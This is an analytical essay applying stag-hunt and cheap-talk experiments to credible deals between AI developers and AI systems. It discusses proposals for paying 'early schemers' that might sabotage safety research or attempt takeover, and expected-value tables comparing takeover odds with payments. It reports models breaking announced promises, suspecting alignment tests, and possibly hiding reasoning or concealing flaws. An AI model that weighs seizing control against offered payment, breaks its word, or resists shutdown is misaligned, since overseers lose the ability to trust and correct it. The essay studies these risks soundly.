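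The stakes were small as well. In the 1990 experiment, a student could earn about $6 to $35 over two hours. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) studied *Friend or Foe*, a television game show where contestants played for between $200 and more than $10,000. Almost half of them cooperated, and the amount at stake made no difference. This is only indirect evidence about stag hunts, because a contestant on the show never did worse by refusing to cooperate. The result suggests that larger prizes don't necessarily destroy cooperation, but the contestants were playing for money they didn't yet have.

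Experiments by Ondřej Rydval and Andreas Ortmann and by Nick Feltovich and colleagues suggest that people tend to avoid a move that is certain to lose them something they already have. Devetag and Ortmann describe this tendency as weak in stag hunts. It favours cooperation when defending guarantees a loss, but not when defending is safe and cooperating alone is disastrous.

In these experiments, a player who cooperated alone lost only a small payment and could usually try again in the next round. The developer in the earlier example stood to lose 96 and had a cutoff of 0.99, while the highest cutoff in the data of Dal Bó and colleagues was 0.91. In an experiment with a cutoff of 0.875, about half of the 40 players cooperated in the first round, but none did by the eighth.

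## Talk, promises and costly signals

The players in those experiments could not send each other messages, but a developer and an AI system could each promise to cooperate before either had to act. If nothing enforced the promises, they would be cheap talk, meaning messages that do not bind the sender or directly affect anyone's payoff. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such promises are worthless in many stag hunts.

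### What a promise reveals

Aumann's game has these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defends |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A defends** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

B does better by cooperating only if it believes the probability that A will cooperate is above 7/8. A's promise can't give B that confidence, because A gains from B's cooperation even when A plans to defect.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the problem by distinguishing two properties of a message. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed does best by doing what they said. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If Susan and Roberto just want to eat together, and she tells him which restaurant she is going to, her message has both properties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither. In Aumann's game,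 such a promise is self-committing but not self-signaling.

In the earlier notation, a promise to cooperate is self-committing if a > c, which is true in every stag hunt. Whether it is self-signaling depends on c and d, the payoffs for defending against a cooperator and against a defender. A player who plans to defend gains c − d by being believed. This gain is 1 in Aumann's game and 0 in the running example.

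Even a sincere and credible message may have no effect, because ignoring all talk is always an equilibrium. If B ignores what A says, A has no reason to choose words carefully, and B is then right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd for people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

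Farrell and Rabin see merit in Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help considerably in his game. They compare the game to a company inviting a rival to restrict output. The company would like the rival to accept even if it planned to cheat, so the invitation is not self-signaling. But antitrust law discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense support the law.

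One possible reason is that Aumann's speaker has already decided what to do. If A is still undecided and expects B to believe the promise, A's best move is to keep it. Farrell had made this point in 1988. He found Aumann's criticism compelling if players choose their move before their message, but much less clear if they speak first.

### Tests with students

Russell Cooper and his colleagues tested the effect of messages in the 1992 experiment in which joint cooperation paid 1,000 and defending always paid 800. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports their results for the last 11 of 22 rounds. No pairs reached joint cooperation without messages, 53 percent did when one player in each pair could announce a plan, and 90 percent did when both could. But a defender in this game gained nothing from the other player's cooperation, so Aumann's argument did not apply.

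Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) changed the payoffs so that even a player who planned to defect would gain if the other cooperated. Joint cooperation paid 1,000, joint defection 700, and defecting against a cooperator 900. Both players could send a message, and 81 percent of messages promised cooperation. Players cooperated only 42 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without messages. When both had promised to cooperate, they did so only half the time, compared with 96 percent in a repetition of Cooper's game.

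Charness tested Aumann's argument with 252 people in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. Joint cooperation paid 90, joint defence 70 and defending alone 80, while cooperating alone paid 50, 10 or 0. In the main version, one player in each pair marked their intended move on a written message, and then both players chose.

About 95 percent of these messages promised to cooperate. Senders kept 94 percent of their promises, and receivers cooperated just as often after a promise. Both players cooperated in 86 percent of all pairs, compared with 16 percent when nobody could send a message. Lowering the payoff for cooperating alone from 50 to 0 made almost no difference.

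Charness also tested Farrell's point by having senders record their move before writing the message. The share of pairs in which both players cooperated fell to 38 percent. Senders still promised cooperation 82 percent of the time, but only 57 percent of those who promised it had chosen it. Of the six groups of players, two cooperated almost always, two soon defected almost always, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

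| Experiment | Does a defender gain if believed? | Messages | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% of pairs | 53% of pairs |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both players | 0% of pairs | 90% of pairs |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton | Yes | Both players | 19% of choices | 42% of choices |
| Charness | Yes | One player, before choosing | 16% of pairs | 86% of pairs |
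| Charness | Yes | One player, after choosing | 16% of pairs | 38% of pairs |

Trust was self-justifying in Charness's main version, where cooperating alone paid 10. A receiver who expected senders to keep 94 percent of their promises would average about 85 by cooperating and 79 by defecting. If the receiver expected them to keep only 57 percent, cooperating would average about 56 and defecting about 76, so the receiver should ignore the promise and defect.

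The gap between Charness's results and those of Clark, Kay and Sefton is harder to explain. When Charness used their payoffs but let only one player send a message, 84 percent of pairs cooperated, so the payoffs were not the cause. He suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that handwritten messages may be more credible than computer messages, or that the groups of students had different expectations of each other.

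A preference for honesty doesn't explain the high cooperation either. Charness had other students play a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of written message. They promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time and kept about a tenth of those promises. The students kept their word when doing so was in their interest if the other player believed them, and rarely otherwise.

### Promises between humans and an AI

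Salib and Goldstein's contract game meets Aumann's condition by a wide margin. An attacker gets 5000 if the other side trusts it and 1000 if the other side also attacks, so a side that plans to attack gains 4000 by being believed. A side that plans to trade also wants to be trusted. A side would therefore promise peace whether it planned to attack or trade, and the other side could not learn its plan from the promise.

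Students in Charness's stag hunts had much less to gain by lying than players in the contract game do. A successful lie earned a student an extra 10 points, worth about seven US cents and equal to a ninth of the payoff for joint cooperation. In the contract game, the gain is two-thirds of the value of peaceful trade if trade is worth 6000. A player who misplaces trust in the contract game also loses far more than any student could.

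Deciding before talking may make matters worse, because talk is more likely to work between sides that have yet to decide. An AI whose training has settled how it will act is like a student who has already filled in the decision form, and so is a company that has already scheduled a model's replacement.

Promises could still help if breaking one carried a penalty greater than c − d. A player who planned to defend would then no longer want to make the promise, so it would become self-signaling. A penalty of just over 1 would be enough in Aumann's game, but in the contract game it would have to exceed 4000, and a successful attacker might leave nobody able to impose it. Penalties are therefore more useful for promises about payment, disclosure or fair treatment than for a promise never to attack.

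### Why an AI might not believe its developer

A developer that wants to make an honest offer to an AI has problems that students in a laboratory don't have. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes several. Developers put models in many invented situations to see what they do, so a model that receives an offer could reasonably suspect another test. It may not be able to tell whether the message comes from the company or from a customer pretending to be it. Developers have also selected, in one way or another, everything the model has seen. And no law prohibits defrauding an AI.

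Developers have good reasons for telling models some falsehoods, and Redwood Research's 2025 proposal *Being honest with AIs* gives four. False information about weapons can make a model harder to misuse, and false beliefs about security measures can make those measures harder to evade. Developers also check whether a model is safe by giving it fake opportunities to misbehave, and they put it in a wide range of strange scenarios to learn how its behaviour generalises. The strange scenarios do the most damage to trust, because they could easily include an offer of payment.

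Suppose a developer makes one sincere offer for every 99 fake ones, and an AI can't tell them apart. The AI should then give any offer a 1 percent chance of being sincere. Making ten times as many sincere offers would raise this only to about 9 percent, while cutting the fakes from 99 to one would raise it to 50 percent. A developer can therefore gain more credibility by making fewer fake offers than by making more sincere ones.

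### Offers large enough to offset doubt

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, also from 2025, concerns "schemers", AI systems that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It counts a schemer as "early" if it has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect to be replaced by more capable successors that may not share its goals, so it has few good alternatives to a deal with humans.

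In the central example, the developer gives money to a foundation that must spend it on the AI's behalf. In return, the AI might reveal how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws it has found. Most of the money would stay invested until people could judge whether the AI had kept the agreement. According to the proposal, the main obstacle is making commitments credible, but a higher payment can make up for some doubt.

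To see how much higher, suppose control of the future is worth 1,000 to an AI, and an attempt to seize it has a 1 percent chance of success. The attempt is then worth 10 on average. The developer offers a payment worth w to the AI if it complies, and the AI thinks there is a probability t that the developer will honour the offer. The developer's checks wrongly fail a compliant AI 10 percent of the time and miss a failed takeover attempt 20 percent of the time, in which case the AI might be paid anyway.

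Complying is worth 0.9tw. Defying is worth 10, plus the chance of an undeserved payment after a failed attempt, which adds 0.99 × 0.2 × tw, or about 0.2tw. Complying is therefore better if

0.9tw > 10 + 0.198tw, or tw > 14.2.

The table shows the payment needed at different levels of trust, then the same calculation for an AI with a 30 percent chance of taking control.

| AI's confidence that the developer will honour the offer | Payment needed with a 1% chance of takeover | Payment needed with a 30% chance |
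|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 439 |
| 50% | 28 | 789 |
| 10% | 142 | 3,947 |
| 1% | 1,425 | 39,474 |

An early AI with only 10 percent confidence in the developer would accept a payment worth about a seventh as much as total control. The AI with a 30 percent chance of takeover would require a payment worth nearly four times as much as total control, which nobody could offer. In stag-hunt terms, a larger payment raises the AI's reward for joint cooperation and so lowers its cutoff belief.

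This method has limits even for a weak AI. Redwood Research warns that an implausibly high offer may reduce credibility. If doubling an offer from 100 to 200 lowered the AI's confidence that it would be paid from 20 percent to 8 percent, the expected payment would fall from 20 to 16. A larger offer would make defiance more attractive if the developer's checks never caught a failed takeover attempt, because the AI would then be more likely to get paid after defying than after complying.

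The payments also have to be acceptable to people. Redwood Research thinks many AI goals would be cheap to satisfy at least partly, such as concern for the AI's own well-being or for a cause like animal welfare. Other goals might conflict with basic human values, and no developer should agree to pay for those.

### Rules for telling an AI the truth

*Being honest with AIs* proposes three ways to make offers more credible, which developers could combine. The first is to stop lying about deals. A company would list the situations in which honest negotiation could be most valuable, such as paying a model to reveal its goals or asking whether it consents to its work. It would then not lie in those situations or stage fake versions of them. The drawback is that researchers could no longer run useful tests of how models respond to fake offers.

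The second proposal is an "honesty string", a piece of text that the company would use only alongside true statements. The company would teach models what it means and block customers from sending it. Experiments could continue as before, as long as nobody used the string in them. Redwood Research knows of no way for a language model to check a secret cryptographic key, which might seem a safer choice, without outside tools that the developer could also tamper with.

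Third, the company could promise to compensate an AI for any harm it suffered by helping the company, especially if it had acted on false information. An AI that believed this promise could treat a doubtful offer as real, because it would be compensated if the offer turned out to be fake. It would have to trust only that one promise instead of judging every offer separately. But keeping the promise depends on people later finding out what happened and still being able to compensate the AI.

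Forethought turned these ideas into a draft company policy. The company would put its most important statements between special tags and commit not to deceive models in tagged statements. The policy has two exceptions. Training data may include discussions in which someone misuses the tags, and the company may test some models with false tagged statements if it has trained those models not to trust the tags.

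Most of the draft concerns enforcement. Only designated staff could use the tags, and the company would log every authorised use. A compliance officer would review the logs and publish a quarterly report. The company would protect employees who revealed violations, and it would not remove evidence of violations from training data. It would also commit not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to any model version it created that did not know about the policy. On compensation, the draft only states an intent and commits the company to saving the data needed to pay later.

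These rules would give the company something to lose by lying, which an ordinary promise does not. A false tagged statement could lead to a public scandal and make later offers less believable. But the company would still control what the model knew about the policy, the logs and the reports. Forethought hopes that advanced models will distinguish real public discussion from invented discussion, or will think it unlikely that a company would bother to fake it. Independent auditors could help by checking the logs, though the model would still need a way to know that the auditors existed.

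### Trustees and costly signals

Under the foundation proposal in *Making deals with early schemers*, the developer would gain nothing by refusing to pay, because it would already have given the money away. The AI would have to trust the foundation's trustees instead of the developer. An AI can't sign or enforce a contract under current law, so people would have to do so on its behalf. Redwood Research expects that legally binding trustees to represent a misaligned AI would be hard, so it recommends choosing people who care about the task.

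Giving up money can also be a costly signal, an act worth its price only to a certain kind of player. Suppose A can publicly destroy an amount k before playing Aumann's game. If A does so and then defends, A gets at most 8 − k. Defending without destroying anything guarantees A at least 7, so A would not destroy more than 1 if A planned to defend. If A destroys k and both players cooperate, A gets 9 − k, which is more than 7 if k is below 2. B can therefore infer that A plans to cooperate if A destroys between 1 and 2, provided that B reasons this way and A expects B to.

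More generally, a convincing signal has to cost between c − d and a − d. If trade in the contract game is worth 6000 to each side, that means between 4000 and 5000. If trade is worth 10,000, the upper limit rises to 9000 and the lower limit stays at 4000. A token donation would not be nearly enough to show that a developer would never attack, but it might be enough to support a small deal.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to such signals. Charness describes a 1993 experiment in which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned the right to play the median-effort game. Groups that paid to play moved strongly towards the best equilibrium, which never happened without an auction. Paying a high price only made sense for someone who expected high effort. But the auction may have selected unusually optimistic players, so it is unclear how much players learned from the price.

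Salib and Goldstein regard giving AI systems legal rights as a costly signal. People could lose a lot by granting these rights, because a company could no longer take an AI's work for nothing or delete the AI at will. But for the signal to work, people who plan to attack must bear this loss as well as people who plan to trade. A legislature that could repeal the rights just before an attack would lose little by granting them. Payments already made, or businesses built around contracts with AI systems, would be harder to undo.

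Political opposition could make the signal stronger. A law would reveal little about how people intended to treat AI systems if it passed easily because nobody expected it to matter, and more if legislators lost political support by passing it. But the signal would still come from a legislature, and the AI might worry more about the company that runs it.

### What developers have promised so far

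Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from November 12, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026). The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

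The ban may give models some evidence that Anthropic takes their interests seriously, and Redwood Research lists concern for AI welfare among the things that make human promises more credible. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic will honour a deal. Anthropic probably gives up very little by adopting the ban, so a company that didn't intend to honour its offers could adopt it too. Research is also exempt, so the ban does nothing to stop the false scenarios that make offers hard to believe.

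Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, December 2026). He also argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

His worry about control makes sense in game-theoretic terms even to someone who disagrees with him about consciousness. An AI that accepts shutdown has no reason to fight, so there is no equilibrium in which both sides attack. Training it to value its own welfare could give it a reason to fight and so create a stag hunt. The objection is weaker if an AI already has goals of its own, because it has something to lose whatever its developer tells it. The objection also applies more to promises of compensation than to honesty tags, since a company can promise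 not to lie without telling a model that its welfare matters.

### Whether an AI keeps its word

The developer has the same problem with the AI's promises, because an AI that plans to attack also gains by promising peace. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, would keep to an announced move. They told each model that it had publicly announced a certain move, told it what the other players had announced, and asked for its actual move. The models played six games, once each, in groups of three to five, with no chance of punishment. On average, they departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

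This figure alone is weak evidence about trustworthiness, because the researchers had chosen the announcements and because it mixes harmless changes of plan with betrayals. One of the six games, Weakest Link, is a stag hunt for several players. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. Suppose a model has announced 5 and the other two players have announced 5 and 2. Keeping its word would earn the model −4, while dropping to 2 would earn it 2 without changing the group's lowest effort.

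In the Weakest Link game, breaking a promise was usually a sign that a model understood the payoffs. In 83 percent of scenarios, GPT-5 chose a different effort from the one it had announced. If the other players kept their word, each change raised GPT-5's own payoff without reducing the group's lowest effort. Qwen3-30B broke its promise in only 3 to 6 percent of scenarios, but it often kept to an announced effort that lowered its own payoff without helping the others.

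In the public goods game, each player can keep tokens or put them into a shared pool. This game is more concerning because every profitable departure from an announcement hurts the group. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83 percent of these scenarios too. Across all the games, the models took 73 percent of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38 percent of those to gain at its expense. Shi and colleagues had another model grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and most of it showed little or no awareness that a promise was being broken.

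Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, then let models make their own promises. Groups of five copies of the same model played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each copy wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and chose a move. These were the results for Weakest Link, in which the best possible average payoff was 5:

| Model | Promises broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
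| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.0% | 2.44 |

Claude's copies all promised full effort and delivered it every time. GPT-5.2 kept more of its promises than Llama did but earned much less. This is possible because a player can keep its word without cooperating, by promising a low effort and delivering it.

Claude's perfect record did not extend to other games. In the first round of the public goods game, its copies broke every promise they made. They did the same in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, in which each diner always does better by ordering the expensive dish. Like Charness's students, they were reliable only when a promise was self-committing. A developer that saw an AI keep its promises in a stag hunt would learn little about what it would do if it could gain more by attacking a trusting side than by keeping the peace.

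When a single copy of Claude joined four copies of GPT-5.2 in Weakest Link, it broke 60 percent of its promises if it had to announce its plan first and 13 percent if it announced last. When it went first, it may have promised high effort before hearing the others' plans and then lowered its effort to match theirs.

In Weakest Link, about three-quarters of the promises that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke followed a private written plan to announce one effort and choose another. Someone who could read such plans might catch a false promise before relying on it, though Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. A model may also keep its word only because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos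 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by paying for things they can check. If an AI reports a security flaw, engineers can confirm that the flaw exists, whatever the AI's motives. If it demonstrates that it can hide its reasoning, the demonstration itself is evidence of that ability. A promise not to sabotage research is much harder to check, so Redwood Research suggests delaying part of the payment until better tools are available. Even when developers can confirm everything in a report, they can't be sure it is complete, since an AI could report nine flaws and conceal a tenth.

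## How AI systems play stag hunts

Language models differed widely in how they played Weakest Link, and they differ just as widely in stag hunts without messages. Simpler learning programs differ too, but it is easier to trace how they reach one equilibrium or the other.

### Language models as advisers

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short stories about AI risks, 317 of which were stag hunts. They took the risks from a catalogue kept at MIT and had GPT-5.1 turn each suitable one into a dilemma between two parties. In a stag hunt, the dilemma might be whether to adopt a safety practice that pays off only if both adopt it. Each story had two versions, one narrated by each party, and described the possible outcomes in words. Each model read the two versions separately and recommended a move to each narrator. The researchers combined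 these two recommendations to determine the game's outcome.

On average, both parties cooperated in 57 percent of the stag hunts and both defended in about 19 percent. In most of the remaining 24 percent, the model told one party to cooperate and the other to defend; the rest were a few refusals and unusable answers. The table shows nine of the models. The last column comes from a second test, which gave the models only the payoffs.

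| Model | Both cooperate | Both defend | Moves differ | Both cooperate, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 9% | 12% | 1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72% | 8% | 20% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 10% | 18% | 43% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 19% | 11% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 27% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 30% | 44% | 32% |
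| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 49% | 31% | 37% |

More capable models did not cooperate more often. GPT-4o cooperated far more often than the newer GPT-5.2. The smaller of two Qwen3 models reached joint cooperation in 85 percent of stories, compared with 38 percent for the larger one.

The mismatches are surprising, because each model was in effect playing against itself. Both parties face the same problem, so a model that considered only the payoffs would normally give them the same advice. Chance explains some of the mismatches, but when Cobben and colleagues repeated a sample of stories from all their games five times, 92 percent of the outcomes matched the most common outcome for their story. The models were probably also responding to differences in how the two narrators described the situation.

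No model was told who was advising the other party, so Cobben and colleagues could calculate the outcome for any pair of models by recombining their answers. Joint cooperation in the stag hunts was about 7 percentage points lower on average when the two models differed. But the test can't show whether a model would cooperate with a particular opponent, or whether it would change its choice after an opponent failed to cooperate.

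The models also had nothing to gain or lose. A model's advice that a company join a safety agreement is little evidence of what the model would do if its own shutdown were at stake.

### Stories and bare payoffs

In the second test, 14 of the models were given a table of payoffs with moves labelled "Action A" and "Action B". Joint cooperation fell from 59 to 48 percent on average, but it rose by 20 points for both Claude models and fell by 62 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

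Llama 3.2 3B had the largest fall, from 79 to 1 percent, probably because it was choosing the same label in every game rather than because seeing numbers made it extremely cautious. It also failed every time in a game where one move is best whatever the other side does, and it succeeded every time in a game where the players only have to match.

Claude 4.5 Opus seemed to respond to the payoffs. It recommended cooperation to both parties in 98 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas presented as stories, but never when it saw only the payoffs. In stag hunts, it recommended cooperation more often when it saw only the payoffs. A textbook player who favours payoff dominance would do the same, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt.

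The resemblance may come from the text that language models learn from, where explanations of both games are common. Among the stronger models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly named the type of game in 91 percent of scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 96 percent, so a model may be repeating the usual analysis instead of working out what an opponent will do. But recognising the game doesn't determine what a model chooses, since GPT-5.2 reached joint cooperation in only 40 percent of the stag hunts with bare payoffs.

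Models might also behave differently because they suspect a test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this, and it found them in only one of 480 stag-hunt samples. That is reassuring, but some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

Cobben and colleagues also tried adding a neutral mediator who recommended a move to each party. Across all their games, this raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points, more than any other change they tried. In one version, they told the models that the mediator was highly reputable and that its past advice had led to good results for both sides. The improvement therefore shows that models tend to follow trusted advice, but it doesn't show that they would trust each other without it.

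### Separating the two standards

The stories can't show whether models follow payoff dominance or risk dominance, because they fix only the order of the payoffs. Joint cooperation is best, followed by joint defence, then defending against a cooperator, then cooperating alone. Cobben and colleagues describe joint defence as risk-dominant, but this order doesn't guarantee it. If the four payoffs were 10, 5, 4 and 0, for example, cooperating would be the better choice whenever the other player's chance of cooperating was above 5/11. Because that cutoff is below one half, joint cooperation would be risk-dominant.

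*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used a stag hunt in which payoff dominance and risk dominance both favour cooperation. A player scored 5 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating alone, so cooperating was the better choice if the partner cooperated more than a third of the time. Language models playing repeatedly in pairs cooperated only 53 percent of the time. Against a partner who cooperates that often, cooperating averages about 2.6 points per round and defecting about 2.1, so the models that defected were giving up points.

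Qiu gave each player a prompt describing one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, so the players were not simply trying to earn as much as possible. Those with "feeling" personalities cooperated more than those with "thinking" ones. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same set-up, removing the personality descriptions cut cooperation from 49 to 7 percent. Most of Qiu's work also used Llama 3.2 3B, which named the type of game correctly in only 11 percent of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios. The 53 percent figure therefore reflects the mix of personalities Qiu chose and how a weak model played them.

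Qiu also placed 50 players on networks. In the stag hunt, cooperation was 59 percent when everyone had four neighbours in a regular pattern, but 52 percent when about half the links were rewired at random and 51 percent in a network with a few highly connected players. In the theory of rare mistakes, local interaction speeds up the spread of the risk-dominant move, which was cooperation in this game. The result fits that theory, but the players also saw how often their neighbours had cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing this information roughly halved cooperation and nearly eliminated the differences between networks.

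A better test would change the cutoff while leaving everything else the same. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) takes a small step in this direction with two stag hunts. In the first, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defend, and if only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defender gets 3. In the second, the corresponding payoffs are 5, 3, 0 and 4. The cutoffs are 2/3 and 3/4, so joint defence is risk-dominant in both games. A model that cooperated in both could be following payoff dominance, or it could just expect its partner to cooperate. A third game with a cutoff well below 1/2 would help show whether a model that defended in both was responding to the risk or would defend in any stag hunt.

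*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game that covers a wider range. Each of two agents can pay a cost k to make a query or can work with what it already has. Both get 0.65 − k if both query and 0.35 if neither does, while an agent that queries alone loses k and its partner gets 0.5. The cutoff is

p* = (0.35 + k)/0.5.

In the main version, the cost of querying, k, is 0.1, so an agent should query only if it is at least 90 percent sure that its partner will. That cutoff would be 0.7 if k were 0 and 1 if k were 0.15. Joint querying is payoff-dominant throughout this range, so a change in payoff dominance could not explain any fall in querying as k rises. Joint defence is also always risk-dominant, so the game is a good test of whether agents respond to the size of the risk.

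Some evidence suggests that models and people favour the same equilibrium. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models with a panel of people and found that GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, leaned towards the equilibrium that was better for both players, as the people did. They may have reached it in different ways, however. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cautions that theories such as risk dominance and global games are useful points of comparison, but don't establish that language models form the beliefs those theories describe.

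### How a learning program reaches an equilibrium

Programs that learn only from their own payoffs don't have this problem, because researchers can inspect everything they have learned. In Q-learning, a common method, the program estimates how much each move is worth and usually makes the move with the higher estimate, but sometimes moves at random to explore. After each move, it shifts its estimate for that move slightly towards the payoff it received.

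Suppose two such programs play the running example and begin by moving at random. Each sees the other cooperate about half the time, so cooperating averages 2 and defending gives 3. Both start to defend more often, which lowers the payoff from cooperating and leads them to defend even more, until they cooperate only when exploring. Risk dominance assumes even odds that the other player will cooperate. That assumption is hard to justify for players who can reason about each other, but it describes the first few rounds between two untrained programs fairly well.

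Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, ran simulations of this kind with payoffs of 3 for joint cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 2 for defending against a cooperator and 1 for joint defence. The cutoff is exactly 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. A program whose partner moved at random would have no clear reason to prefer either move, and small early differences could decide which one it learned.

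The "AI" players were ordinary Q-learners, and the "human" players were also simulated. Both kinds of simulated human followed prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The "learning human" started with no knowledge of the game, while the "aware human" knew all the payoffs.

When the players had no memory of earlier rounds, pairs of AI learners settled on joint defence, while most other pairings settled on joint cooperation. The aware human cooperated by design, so these results don't show that people make stag hunts safer. It assumed that its opponent would make the best reply to whatever it did, so it chose between joint cooperation, which scores 3, and joint defence, which scores 1, and always cooperated. A learner facing this player soon finds that cooperating scores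 3 and defending only 2. In chicken, the same assumption made two aware humans crash every time, because each expected the other to swerve.

Three of the six possible pairings included an aware human. The more informative results come from the learning humans, who usually reached joint cooperation with each other and with AI learners. Under one rule for setting the reference point, however, a learning human and an AI learner settled on joint defence, while two learning humans cooperated about half the time.

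When the players could remember the last two rounds, the AI pairs no longer settled on joint defence, and each AI cooperated about half the time. That rate matches the game's mixed equilibrium, but it may have a simpler cause. The AI learners had come to value both moves equally, and the program chose more or less at random when its estimates were very close. Waldner and colleagues say their model is not meant to predict how people and AI will behave.

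### Learners that avoid risk

A learner can also give extra weight to bad outcomes. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe a standard way to do this. Let r be the learner's degree of risk aversion. It values a gamble at

−(1/r) × ln(average of e^(−r × payoff)).

When r is close to zero, this is almost the same as the average payoff. As r grows, it approaches the worst possible payoff.

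In their stag hunt, joint cooperation pays 4, cooperating alone pays 0 and defending pays 2 whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the learner is indifferent when the gamble is worth exactly 2:

p × e^(−4r) + (1 − p) = e^(−2r).

Solving for p gives the cutoff:

p* = (1 − e^(−2r))/(1 − e^(−4r)) = 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

The table compares this with the running example, where defending pays 3.

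| Risk aversion r | Cutoff when defending pays 2 | Cutoff when defending pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

In the game with a safe payoff of 2, a risk-neutral learner does equally well with either action if its partner is equally likely to choose either one, so even slight risk aversion makes defending the better choice.

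Gonzales and colleagues tested such learners in a simple video game, where two agents collected resources on a grid before they met and received these payoffs. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a total of about 60 per game, while the most risk-averse pairs learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. Learners with no risk aversion also moved towards hunting stag, unlike Waldner and colleagues' AI pairs. The cutoff was 1/2 in both studies, so neither equilibrium was risk-dominant, and in such cases the outcome can depend on details of how the programs learn.

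The cautious pairs, which hunted hare, had one advantage: they coped better with a faulty partner. Gonzales and colleagues made one partner repeat a fixed action some of the time, as if it had broken down. The hare hunters kept most of their earnings, while the stag hunters lost a large share of theirs. But these losses are relative to each pair's own earlier earnings. A stag-hunting pair that normally earned 60 would have to lose more than two-thirds of that to do worse than a hare-hunting pair that lost nothing.

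Risk attitudes have a similar effect in the theory of large populations with rare mistakes. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that when the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the one with the better worst case, sufficiently risk-seeking players reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium in the long run, while sufficiently risk-averse players reach the other. In the running example, joint cooperation becomes risk-dominant only for players so risk-seeking that they prefer an even chance of 4 or nothing to a certain 3.

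Adding one sentence to a language model's prompt can have the same effect as changing r. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) had models play a stag hunt on a small grid, where a shared stag was worth 5 points and a hare 1. The models were told how far each hunter was from the animals and chose a target. In one example, a model answered "Stag" but switched to "Hare" when the prompt also said "You are risk averse." Without such instructions, Llama 3.1 70B was fairly balanced between the two, while Mixtral 8x22B leaned towards the hare.

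In both cases, the researchers chose how cautious the player would be. The experiments show that caution can destroy cooperation even when the payoffs stay the same, but they do not show how cautious a capable AI would be if nobody had set its attitude to risk.

### People paired with machines

Justus and Baber also had ten people steer one of the hunters. The other hunter followed a script, but it moved immediately after the person did, which made it seem to respond. In the rounds the paper illustrates, people tended to go for the stag. Nobody played with a human partner, so the experiment can't show whether people trust machines less than they trust other people.

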